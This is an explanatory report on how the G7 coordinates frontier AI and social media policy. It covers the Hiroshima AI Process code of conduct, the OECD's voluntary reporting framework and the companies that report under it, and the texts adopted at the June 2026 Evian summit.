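# The G7 and the International Coordination of Frontier AI and Social Media Rules

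## What the G7 is and how AI and social media reached its agenda

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum in which the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada coordinate economic and security policy. Their leaders meet once a year, and the European Union also takes part. The leaders first gave the internet, including social networks, serious attention in 2011, mainly as an economic opportunity. They made their first joint commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018, and since 2023 the group has run the Hiroshima AI Process, a dedicated track on AI governance that includes a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The G7 cannot pass laws, so its work on both subjects depends on political agreement among governments that often disagree.

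### Members, presidency and sherpas

Six countries held the first summit in November 1975 at Rambouillet, near Paris, after the oil crisis and currency turmoil of the early 1970s. Canada joined in 1976, and the president of the European Commission has attended since 1977, according to *The G7*, a set of answers by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Russia formally joined in 1998, making the group the G8, and the other members suspended it in 2014 over its annexation of Crimea.

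The G7 has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026). Its members take turns running it, and the presidency changes every January. The presiding country hosts the summit, sets the priorities, decides which outsiders to invite and supplies the staff and money. Canada held the presidency in 2025, France holds it in 2026 and the United States follows in 2027. One host's priorities can therefore get less attention under the next, and members have tended to place longer-term work on AI with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body with permanent staff.

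Most of the negotiating happens before the leaders arrive. Each leader has a personal negotiator, called a "sherpa" after the guides who help climbers to a summit. In France the job traditionally goes to the president's diplomatic adviser. The sherpas for the June 2026 summit first met at Versailles from 20 to 23 January, according to *Analysis on the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026) by the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group. Ministers meet separately. The French Treasury's *France's G7 Presidency in 2026* describes seven ministerial tracks (foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs) and almost 60 working groups, with each track doing technical work that informs the leaders' discussions.

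### Leaders' statements, ministerial declarations and chair's statements

G7 texts look alike, and their wording does not reliably show who agreed to them. A leaders' statement needs the consent of every leader, so a single government can keep a sentence out. For decades the main leaders' statement was the communiqué, a long document that covered the whole agenda. A ministerial declaration comes from the ministers of one track. It commits them to work within their own field and is usually more detailed than a leaders' statement. The presidency can issue a chair's statement, or chair's summary, without the other members' agreement.

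The June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, Canada, shows how a government uses these forms. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that Canadian prime minister Mark Carney asked the other leaders for short joint statements on specific subjects because a dispute over Russia's war in Ukraine could have blocked a single communiqué covering every subject. The leaders agreed to six, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders sign joint statements on critical minerals, AI* (2025), and issued another short statement on Israel and Iran.

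The leaders issued no joint statement on Ukraine, and Canadian officials gave two different explanations. In Global News' *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025), one official said the United States had wanted weaker language than the others proposed. In The Hill Times' *G7 summit wraps without reaching full consensus on Ukraine*, another said nobody had ever drafted a joint text because wording acceptable to all seemed out of reach. By both accounts, Ukraine was covered in the presidency's own document instead. That document, the G7's *Chair's Summary* (2025), says "G7 Leaders are resolute in exploring all options to maximize pressure on Russia", which attributes a position to all the leaders that they had not jointly adopted.

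A chair's text need not signal a quarrel. At Apulia in 2024 Italy issued one on the session with invited guests, which the G7 Research Group keeps in its archive, alongside a full communiqué. The absence of a communiqué is the better sign of division, and 2026 was the second year running without one, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *What Does the G7 Do?*

All of these texts are soft law: principles, codes and declarations that states or firms endorse without legal obligation. In *The Group of Seven*, the German Federal Ministry of Health makes the usual argument for their value, that the members have enough political and economic weight for other countries and international organisations to look to their decisions. Researchers at Toronto go further and call the leaders' promises "politically binding", though a government that breaks one faces embarrassment at most.

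### Why seven rich democracies claim a role in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. The category changes as models improve, so a model that belonged to it in 2023 no longer does. In their October 2023 statement, the G7 leaders (2023) referred instead to "advanced" AI systems, "in particular, foundation models and generative AI". Developers train foundation models on very broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or computer code.

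Few companies can build frontier AI models, and most of the best known are in G7 countries. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London and has an American parent. The G7 countries also have the capital these companies need. They produced about $55 trillion in 2025, roughly 45 percent of the world economy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Many of the regulators who matter to these firms are in the G7 too, above all the European Union, whose rules apply to foreign companies that want to serve its market. Access to customers gives a government influence over developers even if it has no laboratory of its own.

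John Kirton, a G7 scholar at the University of Toronto, uses this concentration to argue for common rules. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), he writes that firms want to avoid meeting eight different sets of regulations, while governments want to stop children from reaching harmful material through a neighbour with laxer rules. He treats AI and social media together, but his argument is easier to accept for social media, where the same services operate in every member state. For frontier AI, his argument depends on the US government seeing a benefit in rules that would fall mostly on American companies.

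The most obvious objection is that the G7 does not include China, the other major centre of AI development. China belongs to the G20, a wider forum whose member states account for about 85 percent of world output and two thirds of the world's people. Raphaël Bitter writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026) that the G7's framework for AI "excludes China altogether", and he regards its claim to universal legitimacy as unresolved. Some members see the exclusion as an advantage. In 2020 Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, justified joining an AI partnership that began in the G7 by citing the need to counter Chinese influence on international standards. The G7, which exists partly to compete with China, can still agree on how its members' firms should behave, but it cannot decide what Chinese developers do.

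### From Deauville to Apulia, 2011–2024

Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, put the internet on the agenda of the G8 summit at Deauville in May 2011. About 1,500 people in and around the internet industry first debated for two days in Paris at the e-G8 forum. A delegation that included Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google then met the leaders for an hour. The organisers claimed in a press release, e-G8 Forum (2011), that the internet had never before been on the agenda of such a meeting. That overstates it, since the G8 had discussed the "digital divide" at Okinawa in 2000. The delegates admitted that they disagreed about regulation, notably on copyright, privacy and cybercrime.

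The G8's *Deauville Declaration* (2011) presented social networking favorably, listing it with cloud computing among the "emerging opportunities" that were driving innovation. In a separate paragraph on children, the G8 leaders called for action against trafficking and sexual exploitation and promised to encourage internet literacy and parental controls. They did not require platforms to design their services differently for minors.

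G7 innovation ministers met in Montréal in March 2018 and agreed on a "shared vision for human-centered AI", while many of them worried about the abuse of personal data on Facebook (*G7 nations agree on a 'common vision' for AI*, 2018). In June the leaders issued the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which has twelve numbered commitments on matters such as research, retraining, privacy and women's participation in AI work. The commitments are softly worded, with the leaders undertaking to "promote", "support", "facilitate" and "encourage". In hindsight the tenth matters most, because in it the leaders backed voluntary codes of conduct, though only as a means to better digital security. Five years later a voluntary code became the G7's main instrument for advanced AI.

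Canada and France wanted something more permanent. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published two days before the Charlevoix text, set out their approach, and the two countries later proposed an international body, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). For a time the United States was the only G7 member to refuse. The first Trump administration feared that a focus on regulation would hamper American innovation, and it joined in 2020 only after the others had narrowed the plan. Kratsios told the Associated Press for *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* that the partnership "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", a point the Americans had worked hard to make clear.

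The partnership that remained was a research forum. Fourteen countries and the EU signed GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members* (2020) and set up working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, with a secretariat at the OECD. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work. The OECD (2024) presented this as a renewal that would bring together 44 countries and welcome developing ones. Science|Business (2024), a news service on research policy, called it an unexpected outcome for a "hyper-ambitious" plan. The second account fits the history better, because France and Canada had given up the body's power to make policy in exchange for American membership, and without that power little distinguished it from the OECD, which already housed it.

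At Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process by telling their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI and hold discussions by the end of the year. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications quotes the mandate in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023). At the Apulia summit in June 2024, the leaders added plans for AI in the workplace and for a brand to support the Hiroshima code, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's summary. They also promised to make their approaches to AI governance more interoperable, so that national rules fit together without being identical, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G7 Apulia Declaration*. Pope Francis, the first pope to attend a G7 summit, warned the leaders in an address that AI could reduce human relations to algorithms, Newsday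 (2024) reported.

### Kananaskis and the turn to adoption

A year later, in the *G7 Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (2025), the leaders set out to get more people and firms to use AI. They created a network of public-sector AI specialists and announced "Rapid Solution Labs" to clear obstacles to AI in government. They also launched an "AI Adoption Roadmap" for small and medium-sized firms, promising access to computing power and a common blueprint for adoption. Ministers were to deliver a work plan on AI and energy by the end of the year, and developing countries were to get help with infrastructure and skills.

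Throughout the statement, the leaders asked for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI, and they promised to raise awareness of the framework developers use to report how they apply the Hiroshima code. They did not mention social media or testing the most capable models before release. Global News called the statement the most detailed on AI from G7 leaders so far, but noted that it had no plan to prevent the large job losses some developers had predicted.

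By one measure this was the most digital summit the G7 had held. The leaders made 150 commitments, and 47 percent of them concerned the digital economy, as Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026) of the G7 Research Group report in *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities*. Their colleague Nancy Scott counts 70 on AI, quantum computing and other digital technology in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, which matches that share. Set beside the two previous summits, the figure looks less dramatic:

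| Summit | All commitments | On digital technology | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima 2023 | 653 | 37 | 6% |
| Apulia 2024 | 469 | 33 | 7% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 150 | 70 | 47% |

The totals come from Goheen and van Nieuwstadt, the digital counts come from Scott, and the shares are calculated from the two. Digital commitments doubled in a year, but their share grew much more because the total fell by two thirds after Carney dropped the long communiqué. Out of 469 commitments, the same 70 would have been 15 percent. Leaders also wrote less on these subjects, with Scott counting 3,927 words in 2023 and 2,157 in 2025. AI stayed on the shorter list because every member, including the United States, could agree to promote its use.

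G7 ministers followed up in Montréal on 9 December 2025, when they published the adoption blueprint and a toolkit for small firms and reported that the public-sector network was running. Their *Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2025) also covers quantum research, semiconductors and competition in digital markets, but it does not mention children. In *From commitments to coordination* (2026), Federica Marconi of the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute, credits governments with substantial progress on adoption and cites the EU's plan to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment. Such plans show that governments want the technology, but they are weaker evidence that the G7 statement influenced them, since each government has its own reasons to spend.

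### One group of ministers, two kinds of problem

The same ministers handle AI and social media partly because the same companies are involved in both. Google develops frontier models and owns YouTube, while Meta develops them and owns Facebook and Instagram. The technology also overlaps. An AI program called a recommender system orders the posts in a social media feed by predicting which ones will hold a given user's attention. Social apps now include chatbots, and the harm from AI-generated images comes when people share them on platforms. In September 2023, G7 digital ministers were already planning joint research on how to identify AI-generated disinformation.

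The evidence differs, though. With social media, governments are responding to harms that users have already suffered, such as sexual exploitation, bullying and the misuse of personal data. People disagree about the scale and causes of some of these harms, but investigators can examine complaints, company records and the users themselves. The most serious fears about frontier AI concern harms that have not happened, or have happened only on a small scale, such as someone using a model to attack essential services. Waiting for victims would mean acting too late, so the work shifts to testing models before release and judging how well the tests predict behaviour in actual use.

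The line between the two can shift. Kirton writes that Anthropic's Mythos model shocked G7 leaders in 2026 by exposing weaknesses in the computer security of governments and companies, which made one prospective risk more immediate. AI can also harm people now, as when a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice.

Governments also have different powers over social media and frontier AI. Any G7 member can set a minimum age for social media within its own borders, and it needs its neighbours' cooperation mainly to make the rule harder to evade. A country without a leading AI laboratory has far less say over how frontier models are designed and released.

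## The Hiroshima AI Process: a voluntary code and public reports

In 2023, the G7's members agreed through the Hiroshima AI Process on a voluntary code for responsible AI developers. They later invited developers to publish reports on how they follow it, which the OECD has collected since February 2025. Developers can choose not to report, and no government checks the reports.

### From principles to eleven actions

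The G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles in October 2023, according to ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025), and their digital ministers adopted a fuller package that December. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describe its two main parts. The principles are meant for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code of conduct gives developers more detailed guidance in the form of eleven actions. In plain words, a developer should:

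1. find, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, before and after release;
2. look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse once the system is in use;
3. publish what the system can and cannot do, and which uses are inappropriate;
4. share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk, including privacy policies;
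6. guard against hackers, physical intruders and disloyal staff;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance through watermarks;
8. give priority to research on safety, security and harm to society;
9. build systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. support and adopt international technical standards;
11. control the data that goes into a system, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

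The code sets no minimum standard for any of these actions. Developers are supposed to assess risks, but they decide how much testing is enough, so one company could test a model for a day and another for three months, and both could claim to follow the code.

At first the G7 also had no way of knowing whether anyone followed the code. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, ministers promised to monitor its use, and under Italy's presidency they asked the OECD to work out how, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer, and the G7 settled the final version in December, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Reporting opened on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic,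 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025).

### The questionnaire

The first version had 39 questions under seven themes. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* ties each theme to numbered actions of the code.

| Theme | Questions | Examples of what the OECD asked |
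|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 8 | How the organisation defines "unreasonable risks", and how it tests whether a model is ready to leave development |
| Managing risks and security | 8 | How it protects unreleased model weights, and whether it tries to detect insider threats |
| Transparency | 5 | Whether it publishes test results and the sources of its training data |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | When it changes its policies, and whether it reports incidents publicly |
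| Authenticating content | 2 | Whether users can tell that they are dealing with AI |
| Safety research | 4 | What it invests in making systems more secure, fair and explainable |
| Public benefit | 4 | Whether it supports AI education and the UN's development goals |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. Organisations could answer nearly every question at whatever length they liked. They did not have to supply figures, and the OECD let each organisation decide which risks were unreasonable.

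The OECD's guidance, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, requires participating organisations to answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge and report again at least every twelve months. OECD staff confirm that each organisation comes from an eligible country, has left no question blank and has provided working links, but they do not assess whether the answers are true.

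### Anthropic's first report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed its first report, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), on 15 April 2025. In 32 of its 39 answers, the company only named the relevant parts of its own website, chiefly its Transparency Hub. A five-part question on security covered cybersecurity, the protection of model weights, the handling of vulnerabilities, the frequency of reviews and insider threats. Anthropic answered all five parts with one sentence referring to two sections of the hub.

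The other seven answers contain some information of their own, part of which a reader can check. Anthropic reported that it publishes a document on each model's capabilities and test results with every release, which anyone can confirm. It also described reminders that users are talking to an AI system, which anyone who opens the product can see. But outsiders can't check its statement that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year after that. Anthropic also wrote that it had signed an agreement to exchange information about threats with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's membership is public, but a reader can't tell from the answer how much the members share.

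Pointing to a website makes the report hard to use as a record, because a company can revise its web pages at any time. A reader who checks the site a year later may find a different answer from the one Anthropic gave in April 2025. Still, pointing to a website is not the same as refusing to answer, since the hub may hold more detail than a form would.

OpenAI filed on the same day and wrote its answers out. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company explained that a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and that one rated "Critical" needs them before development continues. It reported that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had red-teamed GPT-4o before launch, meaning they attacked the model to find its weaknesses. It also named outside assessors, including the independent testing groups METR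 and Apollo, and linked to documents that give some of their findings. OpenAI was vaguer elsewhere, writing that it sorts risks by whether they fall within its "tolerance" without saying what that tolerance is.

### What researchers made of the first round

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analysed the first 20 reports. According to the OECD (2025) summary, many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test their systems, and larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025), a journalist who read the same analysis, described "wide variance" among the reports and attributed some of it to the unstructured form. He also noted that many organisations cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

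Bogen and colleagues examined the quality of the answers more closely. They reviewed 24 reports of 9 to 60 pages, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined this with material on particular models, and one focused on its models. A customer comparing two suppliers could therefore find that one report described company policy while the other described a product. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links.

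The researchers found most answers general and difficult to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not distinguish current practices from plans. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller organisations, although they had the staff to answer fully. The OECD's wording was partly responsible, because a question such as "Does your organization do X?" encourages a short, favourable reply.

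The survey evidence is weaker than the evidence from the reports. The researchers recruited the 110 respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample does not represent the AI community as a whole. They also disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon fund Brookings, and that one of the researchers has since joined Amazon Web Services. Still, any reader can check their main criticisms against the published reports, and Anthropic's report fits those criticisms closely.

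### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, the day before a meeting of G7 digital ministers. OECD (2026) presented it as a streamlined version that smaller firms could manage. It has 31 numbered questions, but the follow-up questions make it long. Respondents first state whether they develop models, build applications on other people's models or put finished systems to use. Symbols beside each question show which of these groups should answer it.

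The larger change is that organisations now answer many questions by ticking boxes, then explain their answers in writing. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, for example, they can tick "independent third-party red teaming" and state whether a government AI safety institute took part. Ticked answers are much easier to compare across companies than essays, but they do not show how long the testers worked, what access they had or what they found.

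Several new questions deal with matters that the first version left vague or omitted:

- Organisations describe the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk unreasonable, or the process they use if they have no formal threshold.
- They explain who has the authority to release a model, and what evidence that person or body needs.
- Those with AI agents, systems that plan and act with some independence, list their controls, such as limits on the tools an agent can use and human approval for sensitive actions.
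- They report whether they test models in under-represented languages and publish statistics on how people use AI, two commitments that companies made at the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi.

These changes partly follow the recommendations Bogen and colleagues made in January, when they asked for questions suited to each kind of organisation and a mix of structured and open answers. They also wanted companies to disclose whether an independent auditor had reviewed any part of a report, who the auditor was and what they found. Version 2.0 has no such question. It has space for companies to name the metrics they use, but does not require them to report the results.

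Companies helped to write the form. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) describes the first version as "informed by leading AI developers", and IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft worked in the informal task force that developed the second. Governments, academics and civil society groups also contributed, but one passage on copyright still reads like a developer's legal defence. It lets a company tick, as a safeguard, AI training that makes "non-consumptive use" of the underlying data. Developers use that argument to claim that they may train on protected works, and ticking the box does not show that a company has done anything to protect the owners of those works.

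### Who reports and who does not

Nineteen organisations reported by the end of April 2025, and the OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0 on 2 October 2026. Seven of the organisations were Japanese each time. The OECD register bears out these totals, and a count by country shows where the growth came from:

| Country | April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 7 | 7 |
| United States | 6 | 6 |
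| France | 0 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 |
| Other countries | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 31 |

France and Canada account for the entire increase. No French organisation took part in the first round, including the six late reports, but nine took part in the year France held the presidency. This suggests that the increase owes more to the host's recruitment at home than to rising interest everywhere. No organisation from the United Kingdom or Italy is on the register in either round, although the framework was developed under Italy's presidency. Four more reports arrived by the end of November 2026, one each from South Korea, the United States, Japan and France.

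OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both rounds. Google reported in the first round and very probably in the second, where one American entry has no legible name. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, joined in October 2026. Amazon filed in October 2025 but had not filed under version 2.0 by the end of November 2026, which put it past the twelve-month limit. Meta and xAI, two American developers of advanced models, appear in neither round. Chinese developers cannot take part, because participants must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China meets none of these conditions.

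Pledges to report have also become less reliable. Twelve of the thirteen companies that pledged at the 2025 launch had reported by the end of April, and Amazon followed in the autumn. For version 2.0, OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged, including Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer. Six months later, only about 20 of them had a new report on the register, and Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI were not among them. Organisations can still submit reports, but the OECD had asked for them by 1 September for its next review.

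The register includes many organisations that do not build frontier models, such as RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Their reports may help similar organisations use AI responsibly, but they add little to what governments know about the most capable models. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers praised "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the framework. Participation had broadened overall, but the main frontier companies involved were largely those that had come forward at the start.

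### The Friends Group, the Partners' Community and the Action Plan

Japan has also sought support from governments outside the G7. In May 2024 it started the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary association of countries that support the aims of the process. Companies and international organisations can join a separate Partners' Community. In October 2025 its members included Anthropic, OpenAI, the World Bank and SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

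The Friends Group and the number of partner organisations have both grown quickly. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 66 Friends Group members and 38 partner organisations in March 2026. Akinai (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the ministry's later lists had 69 countries plus the EU in the Friends Group in August and 52 partners in October.

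Membership requires little of a country, so attendance gives a better idea of commitment. In March 2026, 34 of the group's members, about half, attended its meeting in Tokyo. Nine countries sent someone of ministerial rank, and Japan was the only G7 member among them, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Ministers from Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia and Indonesia attended even though companies from their countries could not file reports. Two months earlier, Bogen and colleagues had counted 13 Friends Group countries whose companies could not file, and urged the OECD to admit them.

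The meeting produced the Action Plan 2026, a one-year list of projects that members and partners would carry out "on a voluntary basis" (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the volunteers for each project. The OECD, Japan and Thailand agreed to run workshops on the reporting framework. Egypt, Singapore and a group of companies that includes Anthropic, Google and Microsoft took on seminars and online material about AI governance. Japan and Singapore, with Fayston Preparatory School, are to study how the framework fits with national rules. This study could matter most to companies, which would have a practical reason to report if they could reuse one set of answers for several governments.

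### Whether voluntary reports are worth having

Supporters argue that the framework lets readers compare developers across many countries at little cost. The first round mostly didn't achieve that comparison, though version 2.0 has made it easier. The claim about cost is harder to judge. Filling in a form costs a large developer very little next to training a model, but Bogen and colleagues heard that small firms struggled to find the staff and expertise. The OECD now invites respondents to estimate the hours and money they spend, so better figures may follow. No other scheme of this kind has both American and Japanese developers answer questions that so many governments endorse. That breadth helps explain why the French presidency's chair's statement of October 2026 named the framework among the existing work that G7 members could use on frontier AI.

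The case against the reporting framework is that nobody outside the companies checks the reports. The companies choose what to disclose, and the OECD states beside the reports that it does not verify them. The OECD can remove an organisation from the framework's public list, known as the HAIP Brand, for giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its report. But it has no inspectors who could discover either, and removal would matter little to a company with hundreds of millions of users. The developers who most need scrutiny can also stay out of the framework altogether, as Meta and xAI have done.

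Defenders reply that critics expect the wrong thing from the reports. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, cites participants who found the exercise useful inside their own organisations because it made departments coordinate and build expertise. Bogen and colleagues describe similar benefits, such as finding gaps and settling who is responsible for what. These benefits are plausible, especially for a firm writing down its AI policies for the first time. But the evidence comes from organisations that chose to report, and it concerns their experience of filling in the form. Nobody has yet shown that a developer tested a model more thoroughly, or held one back, because of the framework.

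A better argument for the defenders is that volunteers will accept only limited demands. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but participants objected. A company has little reason to volunteer for a ranking that may place it last. If the OECD demanded audits and test results, it might get better reports from fewer developers, and it could lose the American companies whose participation gives the framework most of its value. The G7 could not compel them to return because its framework, unlike the EU's code of practice for model providers, has no binding law behind it.

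Governments could still give developers a reason to submit good reports without passing a new law. Bogen and colleagues suggest that Friends Group members and large corporate customers favor developers with good reports when awarding contracts, funding or partnerships. A developer would then lose business by not reporting or by answering poorly. A buyer could also write the developer's answers into the contract, so that a false answer would have legal consequences.

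## The Evian summit of June 2026 and the texts its leaders adopted

The G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026 and discussed AI over lunch with the heads of more than a dozen companies. Their only joint passage on frontier models is three sentences long. It does not mention the Hiroshima framework, though the summit was a chance to strengthen support for it. In the passage, the leaders asked finance ministers, central banks and cybersecurity officials to talk further and share information, but set no deadline.

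### The working lunch of 17 June

The wars in Iran and Ukraine dominated the summit, and the leaders discussed AI on the last day at a lunch with company heads. Newsday (2026) gives the theme of the lunch as "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". According to Kirton, it was only the second time G7 leaders had met company heads in a formal summit session, after meeting internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

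Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic represented the three leading laboratories. A smaller company also attended from every member country except the United States: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (United Kingdom). Meta sent its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Quartz (2026) also listed Salesforce, an American business software company, and Sarvam AI of India among those expected.

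France also invited other governments to parts of the summit. The G7 Research Group (2026) lists Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partner countries, and Qatar, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates as other guests. Partner countries could endorse the leaders' texts. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea endorsed the one containing the passage on frontier AI, but Brazil and India did not.

Kirton says the executives were chosen for their expertise, since no G7 leader knows the field well. That explains the presence of the three big laboratories, but not of Black Forest Labs, known for generating images, or Synthesia, known for videos with artificial presenters. Neither makes the kind of model that had alarmed governments that spring. Bitter sees the list as a sign that the other G7 members wanted their own AI industries and regarded dependence on the United States as a liability. Cohere's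 chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had much the same message. In ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), he said he wanted to extend "sovereign AI" partnerships, in which customers own their models and data, to every G7 country.

That worry had become more pressing on 12 June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline for everyone. France's allies learned how suddenly they could lose access, but the order almost certainly came too late to influence France's plan to seat national companies beside the American ones. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026) reported that the French presidential office had already released a list of executives while it was still night in Washington.

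The lunch produced no text of its own. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had expected the companies to leave with a package of voluntary commitments, according to Quartz, but none of the summit's nine documents contains one. Altman asked in his speech for an international forum to set testing standards, but the leaders did not create one. Gomez told the Associated Press afterwards, "I think the consensus was we need something."

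The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, described the companies at Evian as "quasi-diplomatic players, almost on a level with national leaders". That is a fair description of the lunch, but in the passage on frontier AI the leaders mention "tech companies" only among the groups that finance ministers should involve in their discussions, and they ask nothing of the companies themselves.

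### What the leaders asked for

The leaders adopted nine joint statements, and the presidency added no chair's summary (Kirton, 2026, *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance*). Before the summit, European officials had doubted that the members could agree on the most contentious subjects (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026, *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian*). AI appears in two of the statements. The call on protecting minors online covers chatbots. The *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (G7, 2026) devotes 106 of its about 1,300 words to frontier AI, between a sentence on the monetary system and one on quantum technology.

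Finance ministers and central bank governors have the broadest task. The leaders "ask" them "to further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies. The discussions should also cover what AI means for productivity and labour markets. The word "further" suggests that these talks had already begun. Another meeting could satisfy the request, since it does not require ministers and governors to report back or reach a conclusion.

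The leaders also ask the G7 cyber expert group, which advises finance ministries and central banks on threats to the financial system, to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices". They do not specify which information, so this could mean an urgent warning about a flaw in banking software or a presentation about general trends. The words "as appropriate" leave that decision to the group. Their stated reason is "recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models", which in June 2026 pointed to Mythos, though they did not name it.

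The leaders use their mildest language for national cybersecurity agencies. They "encourage further dialogue" between these agencies and "relevant institutions in existing G7 groups", which could include central banks or the government institutes that test AI models. The word "existing" shows that the leaders did not have a new body in mind.

In the passage, the leaders did not define a level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. They also did not require developers to test models or governments to examine them. They were far more exact on other subjects at the same summit. They aimed to cut their dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths and permanent magnets to under 60 percent by 2030, and they set up a G7 platform for cooperation on critical minerals. They also told ministers to assess progress on children's online safety by the end of 2026.

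Kirton attributes the lack of general commitments on AI partly to the American government, which was still working out its position on common G7 rules after the shock of Mythos. This is plausible, because it had the most to lose from a strict text and could veto one. The choice of finance also has some merit, because bank supervisors already have legal powers over the firms most exposed to an AI-assisted attack and can tell banks to improve their defences without waiting for a law on AI. But they have no authority over how a laboratory trains or releases a model.

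### What digital ministers had agreed in May

Nineteen days before the leaders' statement, the G7 digital and technology ministers (2026) adopted a declaration in Paris that gives AI risk much more space. They made "ensuring that AI is secure" the first of their four priorities, ahead of adoption by small firms, the digital sector's use of resources, and the safety of minors. The UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), a web page introducing the text, labels this part "AI safety", although the ministers used "secure" throughout that part and never "safety".

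Under the heading "Promoting Secure AI", the leaders recognised that people may misuse AI to carry out cyberattacks and develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They also promised to start discussions during the French presidency on making risk assessment methods easier to compare. The discussions were to include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI models.

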